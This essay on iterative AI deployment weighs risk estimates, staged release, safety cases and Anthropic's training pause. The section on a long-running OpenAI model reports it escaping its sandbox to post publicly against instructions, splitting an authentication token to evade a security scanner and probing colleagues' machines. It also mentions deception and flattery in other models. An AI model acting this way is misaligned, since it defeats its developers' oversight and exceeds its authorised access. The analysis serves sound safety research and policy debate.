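In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from earlier experiments and failures. For example, researchers can train a small model to deceive them and test whether their methods detect the deception.

Such practice is useful only if it resembles the real situation. Unlike a cadaver used in surgical training, an AI model may behave differently in an exercise, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

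*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* gives rough estimates of the chance of learning enough. In its scenario, an extremely careful team is trying to make a powerful AI system corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown. The system starts out mostly well behaved and is about as capable as a thousand very clever people working together. Specialists examine its internal workings, and other staff set traps to catch it misbehaving.

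The essay gives a 25% chance that a sudden gain in ability ruins the project, a 50% chance that hidden problems or deception do, and a 70% chance that the team fails because it misunderstands what it is trying to build. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 11\%$$

The essay concludes that the project would probably fail. The dangers may well be linked, in which case the same three estimates allow a chance of success anywhere from zero to 30%. The essay sets aside politics and competition between companies, so a real developer's odds would presumably be worse.

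Wentworth, who considers failure almost certain, replied that training can reward a system for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for schemes, but cannot directly reward it for searching. The system might therefore sound as if it had searched when it had not, without the team noticing. The essay's answer is that each test still provides some evidence, as an algebra exam does about a student. Much of the disagreement is about whether people can recognise a misleading test before they rely on it.

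### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the best recent example of iterative deployment working as intended. The company had built a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring, and they saw failures that the company's tests had missed.

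In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement to the training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, so that it could post there. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

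In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces that were reassembled when the program ran, and wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step might have looked acceptable by itself, so checking one action at a time was not enough.

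OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It found that the model retained instructions less well during long tasks, and trained it to retain them better. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause the work until the user reviews it. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks.

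This is good evidence that small failures can come first and that developers can learn from them. But the model was not hiding its intentions, which made its failures unusually easy to learn from. The replay was also small. OpenAI rated every failure that the safeguards missed as low severity, though a stricter judge might have rated one of them higher. In that case, the model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines.

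OpenAI also did not apply the lesson throughout the company. On the day it published this account, it said its own agents were connected to the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in tests that lacked these safeguards. A developer can therefore understand a danger, have a working remedy, and still suffer a worse version of the same failure a few weeks later.

### The training method that got out

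OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's submission from GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, and together they cut the number of training steps from 3,030 to 2,890. The company Prime Intellect produced one of the six when it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the contest. Opus found the withdrawn submission, used its method and credited it.

This leak did no obvious harm, and it helped the contest. But a method that OpenAI had good reason to keep secret would have leaked in the same way. OpenAI could pause the model and repair the sandbox, but neither step could make people forget what they had read. The citations show where the method went, but a thief or a rival with something to hide would not have cited it.

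### A small risk repeated many times

Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing an unrecoverable failure. The chance of getting through ten releases without one is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. After 50 releases it is about 61%. Nobody has measured the true risk, but a risk that seems acceptable for one release may not be acceptable when repeated over many.

Learning and rising capability both change the risk from one release to the next. If $r_i$ is the chance that release $i$ causes an unrecoverable failure, $g$ is the proportion by which greater capability raises that chance each time, and $\ell$ is the proportion by which learning lowers it, then

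$$r_{i+1} = r_i\,(1+g)(1-\ell) \qquad\qquad P(\text{survive } n \text{ releases}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-r_i)$$

Starting from 1%, some illustrative values give these results:

| What happens after each release | Chance of surviving ten releases |
|---|---|
| The risk stays the same | 90% |
| Learning lowers it by 20% | 96% |
| Greater capability raises it by 30% | 64% |
| Both | 89% |
| Capability raises it by 30% and learning lowers it by 40% | 96% |

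If learning lowers the risk by 20% with each release and nothing raises it, the chance of survival never falls below about 95%. But rising capability can cancel this benefit. If it raises the risk by 30% per release, learning has to lower the risk by at least 23% per release to keep it from growing. In the fourth row, developers learn something useful from every release, but the risk still rises by 4% each time.

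Smaller steps could help. If a developer takes 20 steps instead of 10, each with half the starting risk, the chance of survival without learning is still about 90%, but the developer has twice as many chances to learn. If learning still lowers the risk by 20% after each step, survival rises from about 96% to about 98%. This supports Trager's point about frequent, minor changes, as long as developers have time to learn between them.

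A smooth release may teach developers little about the failures they most need to prevent, but the formula treats learning as automatic. Developers have to infer the danger of an unrecoverable failure from milder ones, which may have different causes.

### New models before old lessons

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The releases were about 16 days apart on average. OpenAI's alert came 68 days after its agents' first unsanctioned message. At Google's pace, a developer with the same delay would release four more models before recognising a fault in the first.

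Such a delay removes much of the benefit of learning. Suppose the risk starts at 1%, learning lowers it by 20% after each release, and capability adds nothing to it. The chance of surviving ten releases is then about 96% if lessons arrive at once and 90% if they never do. If every lesson arrives four releases late, the first five releases all carry the full risk and the chance is about 93%, so more than half of the improvement is lost.

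Some faults appear much sooner. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the flattery in GPT-4o, so a 16-day interval between releases would have left enough time to notice and reverse it. The median intrusion in Mandiant's investigations went undetected for 14 days, which would leave two days for a repair. But the median for espionage was 122 days, or more than seven such intervals. The time needed to detect an AI system that hides its behaviour might be closer to the espionage figure.

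The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the Gemini 4 models belong to one family and some may differ only slightly. Google can also correct several of them at once, since they run on its own computers. But similar models are likely to share faults. By the time anybody found a hidden fault in the first model, it could be present in all five, and customers would have built products around them.

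### Widening access in stages

Developers can keep some of the benefits of iterative deployment while limiting who bears the risk. They might first test a model in isolation, then let their own staff use it, then selected outsiders, and only later everyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company relies on isolation during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use, and on protection against misuse after public release.

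Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos was an early example of gradual release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar release to a small set of partners. Mowshowitz thinks developers can responsibly release closed models more aggressively than open ones, whose weights nobody can withdraw once they are published.

Staged access works best for faults that show up in a small group of users. A few hundred cybersecurity experts might quickly learn how well a model writes attack software, but they would probably not discover that it makes lonely teenagers more isolated. The early stages can also cause harm. The attack on Hugging Face happened before OpenAI had released the model involved to anyone outside the company.

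Anthropic, Amodei's company, is also trying to make hidden problems easier to notice. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company has given outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models similar to what employees have. Evaluators who work inside a company can follow a problem as it develops, whereas METR and Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI, after the incident was over.

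### Safety cases and a cancelled release

A safety case reverses the burden of proof that worried Brundage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. A developer using one has to explain why a model is safe enough before deploying it, and cannot rely on the fact that nobody has proved it dangerous.

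OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

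A safety case also depends on its assumptions being true, as OpenAI found when a model reached the live internet in September. But writing the assumption down made the failure easy to recognise.

That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

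Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that iterative deployment is good only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI met that condition here, at real commercial cost. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Wentworth's argument suggests that developers also need to check any such successor with tests they did not use in training, because a model trained to stop failing particular tests may pass them either because the fault has gone or because the tests no longer reveal it.

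### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had limited staff use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

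As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow a process in which AI systems help build their successors faster than people can check them. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

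If developers applied the 14-day wait to every new model from January 2027, the group's median estimate is that AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain and rest on a generous assumption about how widely the rule would apply.

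These figures measure only how much the steps slow AI down, but the steps can have other benefits. Six weeks could be worthwhile if it prevents someone from stealing the weights, since nobody can recover a stolen model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs. Even if it had, the company could have used the time to improve its security.

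A wait also gives staff time to find a fault before the model helps build its successor. A 14-day wait would have covered the eight days between the start of the Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's alert, but not the 68 days since the first message. A 90-day wait would have covered both. The extra time helps only if people are using and watching the model, because staff will learn very little from an idle one.

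### How much slowing down is enough

Caution costs money and slows development. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. A company that takes such precautions alone may fall behind its competitors. Amodei notes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

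In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei hopes that one company's good practices will push others to adopt them, and calls for legislation that would apply to every company. Amodei favours blocking new models until their safeguards catch up, because this rewards companies for improving safety. Lifland doubts that anyone can yet judge risks well enough for that to work, and prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to check than a safety argument, but it would also restrict a company whose safeguards were good.

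Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much developers still have to learn. Amodei thinks people can make the risks very small without stopping AI development if they make the right choices. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, waits of a few weeks are useful practice, but developers will reach the dangerous models long before they know how to make them safe.
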